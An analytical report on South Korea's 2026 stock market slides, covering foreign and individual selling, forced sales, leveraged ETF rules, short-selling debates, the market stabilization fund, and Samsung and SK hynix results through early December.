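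Many Korean investors were putting their money elsewhere. In the first half of October, they bought a net $3.5 billion of American shares, about 4.7 trillion won, compared with $1 billion in all of September. They especially favored SOXL, a fund that triples the daily return of an American chip index. Individuals also bought 1.16 trillion won of Korean bonds. So some potential buyers of Samsung or SK hynix wanted safety, while others still wanted to bet on chips but preferred to do so in the American market.

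### Forced sales were too small

Brokers were meanwhile selling the shares of customers who could not pay for them. The press widely reported forced sales of 59.3 billion won, the most since late July. 이데일리's *코스피 급락, 피눈물"…개미들 반대매매 무려 '593억원'* (2026) connects this figure with the fall on 13 October, and the other published figures support that date. *미수금 반대매매 사흘간 1758억원…주가 반등에도 부담↑* (양, 2026) puts forced sales from 12 to 14 October at almost 175.8 billion won, and 장 gives 89.3 billion for the 14th alone. If the 13th accounts for 59.3 billion, about 27 billion is left for the 12th, which is plausible.

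Forced sales on 14 October were one and a half times the 59.3 billion won figure, and another 80.5 billion won followed on the 15th. They totalled 298.1 billion won over the seven falling sessions.

Customers have two trading days to pay for shares and 9 October was a holiday, so the shares that brokers sold on the 14th were ones that customers had bought on the 8th. Individuals made net purchases of 2.9 trillion won on the 8th, the most of any day in the table. Some of those buying the dip could not afford their shares, and brokers sold them six days later at lower prices.

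These forced sales were still far too small to cause the crash. On 13 October they made up 0.22% of the main board's turnover. The next day they reached 89.3 billion won, equal to 0.33% of the 13 October turnover. Brokers place such orders in the opening auction, yet the KOSPI opened 0.4% higher on 14 October, the day with the largest forced sales of the slide. Forced sales might have moved the share price of a small company with few buyers that morning, but not the index.

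Ordinary margin loans mattered more. Customers still owed their brokers more than 34 trillion won in mid-October, according to *코스피 추락하는데 '빚투' 34조 육박···증권사 위험관리 시험대* (이, 2026). That was only about a tenth below the May peak, although share prices had fallen much further. The loans then shrank by more than 2 trillion won between 12 and 16 October, according to *빚투 줄어도 반대매매 급증···하락장에 개미들 '비명'* (박, 2026).

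If borrowers repaid the full 2 trillion won by selling shares, they sold about 0.4 trillion won a day, or 1.5% of turnover on 13 October. Some surely repaid from cash instead. Even 2 trillion won would be about a fifth of what foreigners sold on the 12th, 13th and 15th combined. Brokers were also preparing to limit loans concentrated in particular shares, which would leave individuals with less borrowed money to buy the next dip.

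### Buying the dip with leverage

In July, people who bought after the falls chose both ordinary and leveraged ETFs. In October, Lee reported, they mainly bought leveraged ones, including KODEX Leverage in Seoul and Direxion Daily South Korea Bull 3X in New York.

New money in a leveraged fund supports prices at first, but the fund has to sell if the market falls again. After a 7.57% fall, a twofold index fund must sell about 15% of its starting assets and a threefold fund about 45%. On 15 October, that meant 151 billion won of selling for every trillion won in twofold index funds, nearly twice the forced sales that day.

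Funds tied to Samsung or SK hynix alone had to sell even more, since both shares fell further than the index. In mid-July these funds held 11.9 trillion won. If they held half that in October, all of it in twofold leveraged funds and split evenly between the two companies, they would have sold about 1.2 trillion won on the 15th, mostly near the close. That would be 4.6% of the turnover on the 13th.

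Forced sales were too small to move the market, but leveraged funds were potentially large enough. The funds do not seem to have determined the close on 15 October, because the KOSPI ended the day 27 points above where it stood when trading was halted. Some of their selling may have reached Seoul the next morning, since the Direxion fund adjusts its exposure in New York. The index opened 1.8% higher on the 16th, so buyers must have outweighed any such selling.

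### Short sellers and a less useful fear index

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later. When prices begin to recover, short sellers often hurry to buy shares back before their losses grow, which pushes prices up further. In July, investors had sold short 27.7% of the shares of the iShares MSCI South Korea ETF, a large American-listed fund. They closed 43% of those positions within two weeks, Lee reported, which helped the rally into August.

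By October short interest in the fund had fallen to 8.7%. If the number of fund shares stayed roughly constant, short sellers had bought back almost 12% of them in those two summer weeks, more than they could have bought in October by closing every remaining position. Short interest in one American fund is only an indicator of positioning in Korea, and many investors short such a fund to protect shares they already own. Still, a sudden rebound like that of 31 July was less likely with so few short sellers left.

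The VKOSPI, the index of expected volatility, reached 56 on 15 October, which corresponds to a typical daily move of about 3.5%. Some investors treat high readings as a signal to buy, since extreme fear often comes near the bottom. Chung calculated that when the VKOSPI was above 45 during the crises of 2008, 2011 and 2020, the KOSPI rebounded within three months 84% of the time.

He distrusted the signal in 2026, with good reason. A reading of 45 had become normal and no longer picked out unusual moments. People who bought in late June, when the reading was 97, also faced the July crash. The 84% is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from only three crises, and many of the readings behind it must be from neighboring days that led into the same recovery.

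### Had the buyers run out?

Every sale has a buyer, and Korean institutions and individuals were both net buyers on 15 October, so the headline claim in Lee's article that no one was left to buy the dip cannot be literally true.

Buyers wanted lower prices on 15 October than on the 13th. Foreigners sold 20% less on the 15th, but the index fell 7.57%, compared with 5.46% on the 13th. Institutions bought the same amount on both days, while individuals bought 42% less on the 15th. Bad news from the United States also lowered what everyone was prepared to pay, so the shortage of buyers does not explain all of the larger fall. But the larger fall is consistent with Lee's weaker claim that the group of willing buyers had shrunk.

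The rebound on the 16th fits it as well. The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks rebound over 2% on eased chip rout, Fed bets* (2026) attributes the rise to bargain hunters buying large technology shares. Few of them can have been Korean individuals or institutions, since both groups were net sellers. Foreigners, who had started the day as sellers, bought a net 0.34 trillion won, and companies bought about 0.83 trillion. If most of the companies' purchases were part of SK hynix's buyback, the largest net buyer was SK hynix itself, using money it had set aside before the crash.

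Individuals sold again on the next two rising days with known figures, a net 1.09 trillion won on 19 October and 1.13 trillion on 21 October. In effect, they were using recoveries to get out, as they had on 31 July. This is sensible after two crashes in four months, but it also weakens recoveries.

Shares looked cheap relative to expected profits, but people doubted those profits would materialize. Goldman Sachs put the market's forward price-to-earnings ratio at 5.1, meaning that investors paid 5.1 won for each won of profit expected over the next year. If memory prices fell and profits came in at half the forecast, the same shares would cost 10.2 times earnings and be a less obvious bargain. Investors had 97 trillion won in their brokerage accounts and could wait to see how profits turned out.

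## What the Korean authorities did

In July, South Korean officials tried to reduce demand for leveraged funds, and after the October crash they mostly offered reassurance. In late November, with the KOSPI below 4,900, they began preparing a fund through which banks, brokers and insurers would buy shares.

### Limits on leveraged ETFs

The Bank of Korea, the central bank, warned on 5 July that leveraged ETFs on Samsung and SK hynix could make the market more volatile (Lee, 2026, *BOK joins warnings over Samsung, SK hynix leveraged ETFs*). On 15 July President Lee Jae Myung told regulators to act quickly (Park, 2026, *President orders swift measures on risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*). The next day the Financial Services Commission (FSC), the government body that sets financial rules, announced restrictions. The FSC's *Financial Authorities Prepare and Announce Measures on Single-Stock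 Leveraged Products* (2026) describes everything in the table except the mock trading, which came later.

| Rule for single-share leveraged products | Before | After | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New listings and advertising | Allowed | Suspended | 16 July |
| Minimum deposit | 10 million won, partly in securities | 30 million won in cash | 31 July |
| Training | 2 hours | 3 hours, with tests | By 19 August |
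| Mock trading | None | An hour a day for at least five days | 19 August |
| Gap brokers may allow between a fund's price and its value | 3% | 2% | 19 August |
| Smallest trade | 1 unit | 20 units | Planned for November |

The deposit rule changed the most. Customers had been able to count 70% of the value of shares and bonds they already owned, so someone with 14.3 million won of ordinary shares and no cash could qualify. The Financial Services Commission brought the new rule forward from August to 31 July (*FSC Announces Early Implementation of Strengthened Deposit Requirement for Single-Stock Leveraged Products*, 2026). Money from selling other shares now counted only when it arrived, two trading days after the sale. The rule also covered similar funds listed abroad, so investors could not avoid it by buying in Hong Kong.

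On 28 July, while the KOSPI was falling 10.84%, the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, suggested limiting these funds to 20% of a person's financial investments, Lee reported. Officials adopted the idea of a limit at an emergency meeting the following evening. They also promised higher trading costs and a legal basis for emergency measures, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). The 20% figure was still only an example, 김 reported. A day later the FSC said that brokers would set a limit for each account, but it had not settled the criteria or the dates, according to 윤's *레버리지 ETF에 계좌별 한도 적용해 올인 투자 막는다* (2026). The FSC's 12 August announcement set a date for mock trading but none for the limits or the extra costs.

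Officials were looking to Hong Kong as a model for the emergency powers. Fund managers there may change a fund's multiple. A leveraged fund must trade each day in proportion to L(L − 1), where L is the multiple, so lowering it from 2 to 1.5 would make those trades 62.5% smaller. That would address the selling near the close more directly than a test for buyers. But the change itself would require a large sale, since a fund with assets of 100 would have to cut its exposure from 200 to 150. Regulators would therefore need to do this on a calm day.

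Critics doubted that the deposit would stop people who were already trading tens or hundreds of millions of won, according to Financial News (2026). They also objected that it restricted individuals but not foreigners or institutions. The FSC expected the market for these products to shrink from about 12 trillion won to 4–5 trillion.

Trading in the funds fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). This comparison somewhat overstates the rule's effect, because 30 July was the last day before the rule began and came right after two circuit breakers. Net withdrawals from 4 to 10 August were 1.4 trillion won, much smaller than the drop in trading. How much the funds sell after prices fall depends on their assets, not on how often people trade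 them, so the rule probably reduced speculation more than it reduced that selling.

The deposit rule did little about the leveraged buying in October because it applies only to funds that track a single share, and many people chose funds that follow a whole index.

Parliament returned to the question of who was responsible on 19 October. Lee Chan-jin, head of the Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects financial companies, said his staff had hurried their reviews to meet the FSC's schedule. *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered* (Jun, 2026) reports that policymakers had still not explained who chose that schedule or why.

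### Reassurance in October, relief for borrowers in November

After the market closed on 15 October, the financial authorities held an emergency meeting. They called the selloff excessive, citing the speed of the fall and the pattern of trading, and said that Korea's main industries were earning good profits and its economy was sound, Lee reported. The statement about profits was accurate, but investors were worried about profits in 2027 and 2028. The authorities' statement did not stop the fall, and the KOSPI closed another 15% lower on 25 November.

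President Lee argued against doing more, even though he had campaigned on a KOSPI of 5,000. On 19 October he told reporters that direct government intervention in the stock market was "undesirable" and that trying to influence share prices could cause serious problems, according to *Taiwan, China tap market rescue funds. Why won't Korea?* (Lee, 2026).

On 9 November the government suspended the rule that a customer's shares must be worth at least 140% of their margin loan. The suspension lasts until 31 January 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *Kyobo Securities, Grace Period for Forced Sales Related to Market Stabilization Measures* describes a similar three-month suspension in an earlier downturn.

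A customer who borrowed 57 to buy shares worth 100 reaches that limit when the shares fall to 80. If the broker sells then, the customer keeps 23 after repaying the loan. If the broker waits, the customer has 33 if the shares recover to 90, but only 3 if they fall to 60. Below 57, the broker may lose money too. The suspension therefore reduces selling during a crash at the risk of larger losses later.

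The measure was also optional. *KOSPI rout fuels calls for bolder stabilization measures* (Lee, 2026) reports that brokers could still sell when the shares fell too far, and that customers kept paying interest. Forced sales had been small compared with foreign selling, so even a complete halt to them would not have changed the market much.

Many individual investors wanted the government to buy shares instead. Yeom Seung-hwan, a director at LS Securities, said on the radio that intervention might be necessary because so many people had invested and conditions were abnormal. Taiwan and China had already used rescue funds that month. On 22 November Jung Jeom-sik, floor leader of the opposition People Power Party, called for emergency measures before what he feared would be a "Black Monday". In July, lawmakers from his party had accused the government of putting higher share prices ahead of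 stability.

### The market stabilization fund

On 22 November, the finance minister, the central bank governor and the heads of the two financial regulators agreed to prepare the stabilization fund. The KOSPI had closed at 4,869.96 two days earlier. Anna Wu, founder of the Australian firm Floodlines Research, had called the fund Korea's "last bullet" and said a KOSPI below 5,000 might persuade officials to use it.

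State-run banks, the five largest financial groups (KB, Shinhan, Hana, Woori and NH NongHyup), brokers and insurers finance the fund. They pledge amounts in advance and pay when the FSC decides to activate it, according to *Can 2008-era tool stop the latest market rout?* (Choi, 2026). The fund mainly buys index products, such as ETFs that track the KOSPI 200, so a large part of any purchase would go to Samsung and SK hynix, whose shares foreigners had been selling most heavily.

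Korea has used stock market stabilization funds only in 1990, 2003 and 2008. The last one spent about 515 billion won between November 2008 and March 2009. The KOSPI reportedly rose 5.8% on the day it began buying, but the index had already reached its closing low on 24 October 2008. The fund may have helped the recovery, but it did not stop the main fall.

In March 2020 financial institutions pledged 10.76 trillion won to a market stabilization fund and paid in 1 trillion, but the fund bought nothing because shares rebounded. Preparations in 2022 and 2024 also ended without purchases. *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout* (Lee, 2026) credits the preparations with helping to calm the market each time. They may have helped, but their effect is hard to separate from everything else that was lifting prices, such as the worldwide recovery in shares in 2020.

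Institutions began paying into the 10.76 trillion won fund again on 30 November 2026, with about 1 trillion won available at first. Officials also planned to enlarge the fund, by an amount that depended on new pledges, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Plans to Expand $8.1 Billion Stock-Market Stabilization Fund* (2026). A banking official told Lee that the fund could exceed 20 trillion won, but each institution was waiting to see how much the others would commit.

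Foreign investors sold a net 224 trillion won of main-board shares between the start of 2026 and 27 November, or about 1 trillion per trading day. On 15 October they sold 3.62 trillion. The table shows how many days of such selling the fund could match with purchases.

| Money available | Days at the year's average pace | Days at the pace of 15 October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion won (first payment) | 1 | 0.3 |
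| 10.76 trillion won (existing pledges) | 11 | 3 |
| 20 trillion won (discussed) | 20 | 5.5 |
| 30 trillion won (upper end of one analyst's minimum) | 30 | 8.3 |

The fund was also smaller relative to the market than in 2020. Hanwha Investment & Securities calculated that the pledges were worth 0.92% of the Korean stock market in March 2020 but only 0.25% on 20 November 2026. Restoring the 2020 ratio would take about 40 trillion won. Manishi Raychaudhuri, who runs Emmer Capital Partners in Hong Kong, thought foreign selling would overwhelm any fund smaller than 25–30 trillion won. He put the KOSPI's total value near 3,000 trillion won, but Hanwha's percentages imply about 4,300 trillion, so by his reasoning the fund may need to be even larger.

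These comparisons are somewhat too harsh. Other investors were already buying most of what foreigners sold, and the fund would only have to add to their demand. Koh Yeon-soo, an analyst at Hana Securities, expected an extra buyer to help break the cycle of forced selling and worsening sentiment. Wu was more doubtful. She thought the fund could lift the market but not change its direction, because the trouble came from a worldwide loss of confidence in AI and chips. Buying into a continuing decline would also let foreigners sell at better prices, at the expense of the institutions paying into the fund.

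Announcing the fund had mixed results. The KOSPI fell 3.31% on Monday 23 November, the first session after officials agreed to prepare it. *KOSPI surges over 4%, Kosdaq gains top 8%* (Lee, 2026) reports that investors hoped for progress on the fund on 27 November, when the index rose 4.34%. It rose another 6.21% on 30 November. Investors may have reacted more strongly to payments than to a promise to prepare the fund, but chip shares had other reasons to rise that week.

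As of 1 December the fund had bought no shares. Officials kept the conditions for using it secret because they feared the market would react to them. Finance minister Lee Hyoung-il said they would decide on timing and size as conditions developed (Jun, 2026, *Korea ready to deploy market stabilization fund if conditions warrant*). He expected AI investment to keep growing in the near term and pointed to the chipmakers' long-term orders and rapidly falling inventories.

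Expanding the fund requires banks to set aside capital even before it buys anything. Regulators count 40% of an unpaid pledge as a risky asset, so a bank that pledges 1 trillion won has to hold capital against 400 billion won. If it needs capital equal to 10% of such assets, the pledge ties up 40 billion won. The financial groups asked the FSC to reduce the 40%, and regulators were considering looser rules on capital and liquidity. Looser rules would make pledges cheaper but leave the banks with less protection against losses on the shares.

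The government also encouraged buying in a cheaper way, by allowing listed companies to place larger daily orders for their own shares for three months from 24 November. This helps only if companies want to buy. Samsung's and SK hynix's earlier buyback programs had ended by 21 October, and SK hynix's new one was smaller and spread over a longer period.

### The dispute over short selling

Demand for a ban on short selling had been growing since July. A petition to parliament gathered more than 10,000 signatures in two days, according to 李 in *报道：韩国交易所内部考虑暂时禁止卖空、收窄±30%涨跌幅限制*. Short sellers add to the supply of shares when few people want to buy, and an analyst at Hana Securities argued that a ban would remove some of this selling during a panic. He also thought earlier bans had shown investors that the government would not let prices fall indefinitely. A South Korean news agency reported that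 the Korea Exchange had checked whether it could ban short selling and narrow the 30% daily limit on a share's price movement. The exchange denied studying either measure.

Short sales on the KOSPI and Kosdaq markets totaled 21.6 trillion won from 2 to 19 November, and foreigners made 75.1% of them. Supporters of a ban on short selling could cite these figures, although they are gross figures and do not subtract the shares that short sellers bought back.

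Kim Nam-jong of the Korea Institute of Finance found little sign that short selling had driven the decline. Short selling averaged 1.6 trillion won a day in the fourth quarter up to 20 November, down from 2.1 trillion in the third quarter, according to *韓, 대만 공매도 제한 따라가면 MSCI 선진국 편입 부담* (임, 2026). Its share of all trading barely changed, from 4.5% to 4.7%. If short sellers had caused the crash, that share should have risen more, though they could still have hurt particular companies on particular days.

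Korea's last short-selling ban doesn't support the case for a ban either. It began in November 2023, after repeated cases of illegal short selling, and lasted until the end of March 2025. It clearly didn't prevent the crash of August 2024, when both Korean markets fell so far that circuit breakers halted trading. Most of the KOSPI's rise to 9,000 came after short selling resumed, so short selling didn't prevent a rally, though many other things also changed in those years.

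The ban hurt Korea's effort to be classified as a developed market by MSCI, an American index company whose country categories guide many global funds. In June 2024 MSCI lowered its rating of Korea's short-selling rules from "no major issues" to "improvements needed". It raised the rating after the ban ended, but some investors still worried that the rules could change suddenly.

In June 2026 MSCI again left Korea off the list of countries it was considering for promotion to developed-market status. The main reason was that investors could not freely trade the won abroad, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul to continue push for MSCI developed market status bid* (2026). MSCI also considered the monitoring requirements for short sellers burdensome, so a new ban on short selling would have worsened an issue Korea had not fully resolved. On 6 November MSCI's chief executive, Henry Fernandez,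 said Korea first had to show that its reforms worked, according to EconoTimes' *MSCI Says South Korea Must Prove Reforms Before a Possible Market Upgrade* (2026). The government said it had completed 30 of 39 measures by mid-August.

Promotion to developed-market status would bring in money from funds that follow developed markets, but funds that follow emerging markets would have to sell their Korean shares. The more immediate danger of a short-selling ban was increased foreign selling. Many funds that own Korean shares limit their losses by shorting other Korean shares or the index. If they cannot short, they may sell the shares they own to reduce risk. Foreign brokers were already asking Korean firms in November whether a ban could return without warning, according to EconoTimes' *Korea Herald Reports Foreign Brokerages Asked About Possible South Korean Short-Selling Ban* (2026).

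Taiwan restricted short selling heavily. It cut the daily limit on short sales of a company's shares from 30% of their average daily volume to 1%, raised the minimum deposit from 90% to 150%, and banned short sales below the previous day's close for shares that had just fallen. When reporters asked Lee Hyoung-il whether Korea would follow, he replied that it already had similar rules and was stricter than other advanced economies. Korea limits the prices at which short sellers can place orders, can restrict short selling in a share that attracts too much of it, and since March 2025 has used a computer system to block short sales of shares the seller has not borrowed.

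Korea settled for three months of closer monitoring for illegal short selling. At a meeting chaired by President Lee on 13 November, Kim Jin-wook, chief economist at Citi Korea, had suggested another way to discourage short sellers. Foreign investors had told him that merely signaling that the stabilization fund might be used would reduce short selling, because short sellers would risk having to buy shares back at prices the fund had pushed up.

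## From late October to early December: earnings, a deeper fall and a rebound

On 3 December 2026 the KOSPI closed at 5,518.27, less than 1% below its close on 15 October. In between, it fell another 15%, then regained nearly all of that loss. During those seven weeks Samsung and SK hynix reported record operating profits and signed up more customers for years ahead. Demand for memory held up better than investors had feared in mid-October, but doubts grew about how customers would pay for it.

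### Third-quarter results and orders

SK hynix published its results on 28 October and Samsung a day later. Amounts are in trillions of won, and price changes are relative to the second quarter.

| | Samsung | SK hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 195.3 | 104.6 |
| Operating profit | 107.4 | 83.3 |
| Operating profit from chips | 106.5 | 83.3 |
| Operating margin on chips | 72% | 80% |
| Net profit | 75.1 | 39.8 |
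| Average DRAM price | +20% | High 20s, in % |
| Average NAND price | Nearly +10% | Mid-20s, in % |
| Customers with long-term contracts | 10 | 14 |

SK hynix's operating profit was 8% above the consensus that Nam cited, after falling about 5% short in the second quarter. Samsung's was only 1.6% above expectations, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026), and investors had known the figure since its preliminary announcement on 8 October. But S&P Global (2026) reported that in August analysts had expected Samsung's revenue to be 211 trillion won, which was 8% more than the actual figure. Samsung's net profit was 16% below a forecast cited in 每日经济新闻's *三星电子第三季度净利润75.21万亿韩元，预估89.06万亿韩元* (2026).

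SK hynix's net profit fell 58% from the second quarter, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*, although its operating profit rose 38%. Non-operating items had inflated second-quarter net profit, so the drop is a poor measure of how the memory business performed.

The slowdown in profit growth matters more. Samsung's chip division and SK hynix together earned 35.6 trillion won in the last quarter of 2025. Their combined profit rose 156% in the first quarter of 2026, 64% in the second and 27% in the third, when it reached 189.8 trillion won. The increase also shrank in won terms, from 58 trillion in the second quarter to 40 trillion in the third.

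Samsung expected higher shipments to contribute more to its growth in the fourth quarter. It shipped only a few percent more DRAM and NAND in the third quarter, but planned to ship 15–20% more DRAM and about 15% more NAND in the fourth, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026). If DRAM prices rose by the 10–15% that TrendForce forecast, Samsung's DRAM revenue would grow by 27–38%. But the extra chips would reduce the shortage that was pushing up prices. If Samsung makes about a third of the world's DRAM, its plan would add 5–7% to world supply. TrendForce put the year's shortage at 1–2% of demand. Demand was also growing, so the extra supply would not necessarily have caused a glut.

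Both companies had already agreed on volumes and prices for their 2027 HBM. According to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026), Samsung had sold all of its 2027 HBM at its target prices, and customers were asking for more. Samsung was negotiating long-term memory contracts with ten more customers, including makers of phones, cars and network equipment, and wanted such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030. It expected the gap between AI demand and supply to be wider in 2027 than in 2026, and supply to remain tight in 2028.

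This contradicts Hock Tan's suggestion in October that the memory shortage might end within a year. The companies have an interest in predicting a longer shortage, but the HBM agreements are better evidence than a forecast because customers have accepted the prices. However, the agreements cover only part of what the two companies sell and provide little evidence about 2028.

Samsung had also caught up in HBM. Sales of its newest generation, HBM4, more than tripled in a quarter and made up 60% of its HBM revenue. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) cites an estimate by the American research firm Bernstein that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in HBM sales. SK hynix replied that its HBM4 production was yielding more usable chips than planned. Which company wins makes little difference to the KOSPI, since both are in the index, but a price war between them would hurt it.

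Both were spending heavily to expand. Samsung planned capital expenditure of 84.4 trillion won for 2026, 91% of it on chips, and its chip division earned more than that in the third quarter alone. SK hynix planned to build the shells of new factories early, open their cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand required. According to 董, its managers argued that more factories would not automatically increase supply, because advanced memory takes more steps to make and each new process adds fewer bits than the last. That should slow the growth of supply, but a company that has paid for a building has a reason to install machines in it, especially if its rivals are doing the same.

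The industry was already losing some customers because of the high prices. Samsung's phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won despite higher sales, and its television and appliance businesses lost another 0.2 trillion, according to *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조* (박, 2026). *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) cites a report by the research firm Omdia, which found that the world smartphone market had shrunk by 20% in a year. Memory makers could ignore this as long as data centers bought all the chips that phone makers did not.

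### What the cloud companies reported

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta announced their third-quarter results during the same days. They still planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and their cloud sales were growing fast, so they did not seem about to stop buying memory.

Their shareholders paid more attention to the cost. *KOSPI falls 3.48% as US tech earnings fuel AI investment concerns* (Jun, 2026) reports that Alphabet's results were weaker than expected and its free cash flow was further below zero, while Amazon's profit and next-quarter guidance fell short of forecasts. Alphabet's shares lost 12.64% in a day, and Micron's fell 4.98%. When a company's share price drops because investors think it spends too much, it comes under pressure to spend less, whatever its managers think about AI.

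SK hynix, by contrast, expected cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by more than 60% in 2027, and pointed out that the electricity supply they had secured was growing by over 100%. For the four American companies, a 60% increase would mean spending about $440 billion more than in 2026. That is more than the almost $368 billion of bonds that cloud companies and data-center developers had sold in 2026 by late October. The companies' growing cash flow from operations would cover part of the increase, but they would probably have to borrow a lot of the rest. The late-October results therefore supported both SK hynix's view of demand and the October worry that a shortage of money could limit AI building before a shortage of demand did.

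One October fear did fade. The Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged at its late-October meeting, by ten votes to two, 每日经济新闻 reported.

### The index from 19 October to 3 December

The table gives closing levels. For several dates, the level or change comes from the next session's figures or published percentages, and "about" marks the less exact values.

| Date | KOSPI | Change on the day | Main news |
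|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October | 5,768.01 | +1.76% | Institutions buy after the crash |
| 20 October | 5,552.74 | −3.73% | Profit-taking in chips, protests in France |
| 29 October | 5,937.66 | – | Samsung's full results |
| 30 October | 5,730.74 | −3.48% | Alphabet's and Amazon's results |
| 5 November | 5,383.80 | – | Last close before the November halt |
| 13 November | about 5,291 | – | – |
| 20 November | 4,869.96 | −5.21% | Doubts about returns on AI investment |
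| 23 November | about 4,709 | −3.31% | Losses on Wall Street |
| 25 November | about 4,690 | – | Last close before the rebound |
| 1 December | 5,284.58 | +1.21% | Record exports |
| 2 December | 5,348.86 | +1.22% | Foreign buying |
| 3 December | 5,518.27 | +3.17% | Rally in power equipment |

The first bounce after the crash lasted two sessions. On 20 October the index opened 0.6% lower and kept falling. Investors traded 16 trillion won of shares that day, about 40% less than on 13 October. Lee Kyung-min of Daishin Securities blamed the fall on unresolved worries about the credit risks and profitability of AI investment, according to Yonhap's *Seoul stocks slide nearly 4% on AI jitters, unrest in France* (2026).

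SK hynix's results brought a stronger recovery. Its shares rose 10.89% on 28 October, and the KOSPI gained more than 6% to pass 6,000 again. The next day, Samsung confirmed its record profit and announced a dividend of 30 trillion won for the quarter. Its shares still fell about 5% during the session, according to a headline carried by 이데일리's *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026).

Korean shares fell on 30 October in response to the American results. SK hynix lost 7.08% and Samsung 3.02%, and a sell-side sidecar took effect for the first time since the October crash. The KOSPI fell 207 points that day, 177 of them at the open. In the October slide, most of the loss had come during Korean trading hours, so this fall was a much more direct reaction to news from the United States.

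On 6 November the exchange triggered its tenth circuit breaker of the year, halting trading at 9:03 a.m., soon after the open. Investors feared that new rules would slow data center construction after the Democrats' sweeping victory in the American midterm elections, according to Yonhap's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The index had fallen 8.55% to 4,923.47, its first time below 5,000 since 6 February, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). Samsung was down almost 10% and SK hynix almost 12%.

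An election doesn't cancel memory orders, but even a small delay in building could affect prices considerably, because TrendForce's estimate of the DRAM shortage was so small. Servers were expected to take about half of all DRAM bits in 2026, so if cloud companies put off 4% of their server purchases, total demand would fall by about 2%, enough to eliminate the shortage. But investors had no rules to assess yet, and by 13 November the index was more than 7% above its level at the halt.

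The next decline was slower at first. Lee reported that the KOSPI lost 2.9% from Monday to Thursday of the following week and another 5.21% on Friday 20 November, its first close below 4,900 in about ten months. On Monday 23 November it was down more than 5% before noon. Yonhap's *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) gives the index as 4,211.00 at 11:34 a.m. This must be a misprint for 4,621.00, because the same report puts the fall at 248.96 points, or 5.11%. At 4,211 the index would have been down 13.5%, and the exchange would have halted all trading at about 4,480.

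By 25 November the KOSPI had fallen 48.5% from its record close in June, more than the median fall of 43.7% in the earlier crises that Lee Kyung-min had used for comparison. Anyone who bought when the fall reached that median, expecting it to stop there, would have faced further losses within days.

The index then rose for six sessions in a row, gaining almost 18%. Foreigners led the buying this time. In the four sessions to 2 December they bought a net 6.1 trillion won of shares, mostly in chip and power equipment companies (Park, 2026, *KOSPI pares 3% intraday gain as Nvidia CEO's testimony weighs*). That was under 3% of what they had sold since January. Individuals used the recovery to sell, as they had in July and October, selling a net 2.4 trillion won on 3 December alone.

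The rally also depended less on memory chip stocks than the falls had. HD Hyundai Electric, which makes transformers and other power equipment, rose 20% on 3 December after the US House of Representatives passed an economic bill, and the nuclear equipment maker Doosan Enerbility rose 12%, according to *KOSPI rises for 6th day to hit 5,500* (Lee, 2026). Samsung and SK hynix contributed a little under half of that day's gain, based on their October index weights adjusted for price changes.

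Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities thought the rally was already losing strength. Hopes for the stabilization fund and a belief that shares had fallen too far were supporting the market, but on 1 and 2 December the index gave up much of each day's gain before the close. Investors were also newly worried because NVIDIA's chief executive had privately told American lawmakers that some of the company's AI chips had reached China indirectly. Stricter export controls could reduce sales for both NVIDIA and its memory suppliers.

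Lee Kyung-min calculated that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had fallen as much as 34% from its peak, compared with 45% for Samsung and 54% for SK hynix. His figure of 40% for the KOSPI is too low to be its largest fall, and is close to the loss that remained on 3 December. The ranking of the other three still makes sense, given how much memory profits swing and how completely SK hynix depends on them.

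### Record sales and falling shares

On 1 December the trade ministry reported that South Korea had exported more than $121.6 billion of goods in November, the most in any month and twice as much as a year earlier. Chip exports rose 264.9% and made up 51.8% of the total, according to *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment* (Lee, 2026). The KOSPI had fallen below 4,900 during November.

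These facts are compatible because exports count chips that customers have already ordered, while a share price depends on profits for many years ahead. Take a company that earns 100 a year while memory is scarce and 30 a year afterwards, and investors who want a return of 10% a year. The value of its shares is

value = 100/1.1 + 100/1.1² + … + 100/1.1ⁿ + (30/0.1)/1.1ⁿ

where n is the number of good years left. The last term is the value today of earning 30 a year forever after that.

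| What investors expect | Value of the shares | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Four good years | 522 | – |
| Four good years, the first 10% better than forecast | 531 | +2% |
| Two good years | 421 | −19% |

A result 10% above forecast adds 9 to the value, while losing two good years takes away 100. A share price can therefore fall even in the week of a record quarterly result if something makes investors expect the boom to end sooner. Signs of a longer boom can likewise raise the price. SK hynix's shares probably jumped on 28 October more because of its contracts and its forecast of a shortage until 2030 than because of its latest profit.

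### How cheap were Korean shares?

Global investment banks thought the October crash had made Korean shares more attractive. The forward price-to-earnings ratio of 5.1 that Goldman Sachs gave in October certainly looks low. But the ratio is only as reliable as the profit forecast in it. At the same share price, it changes like this:

| Profits over the next year | Price-to-earnings ratio |
|---|---|
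| As forecast | 5.1 |
| 25% lower | 6.8 |
| 50% lower | 10.2 |
| 75% lower | 20.4 |

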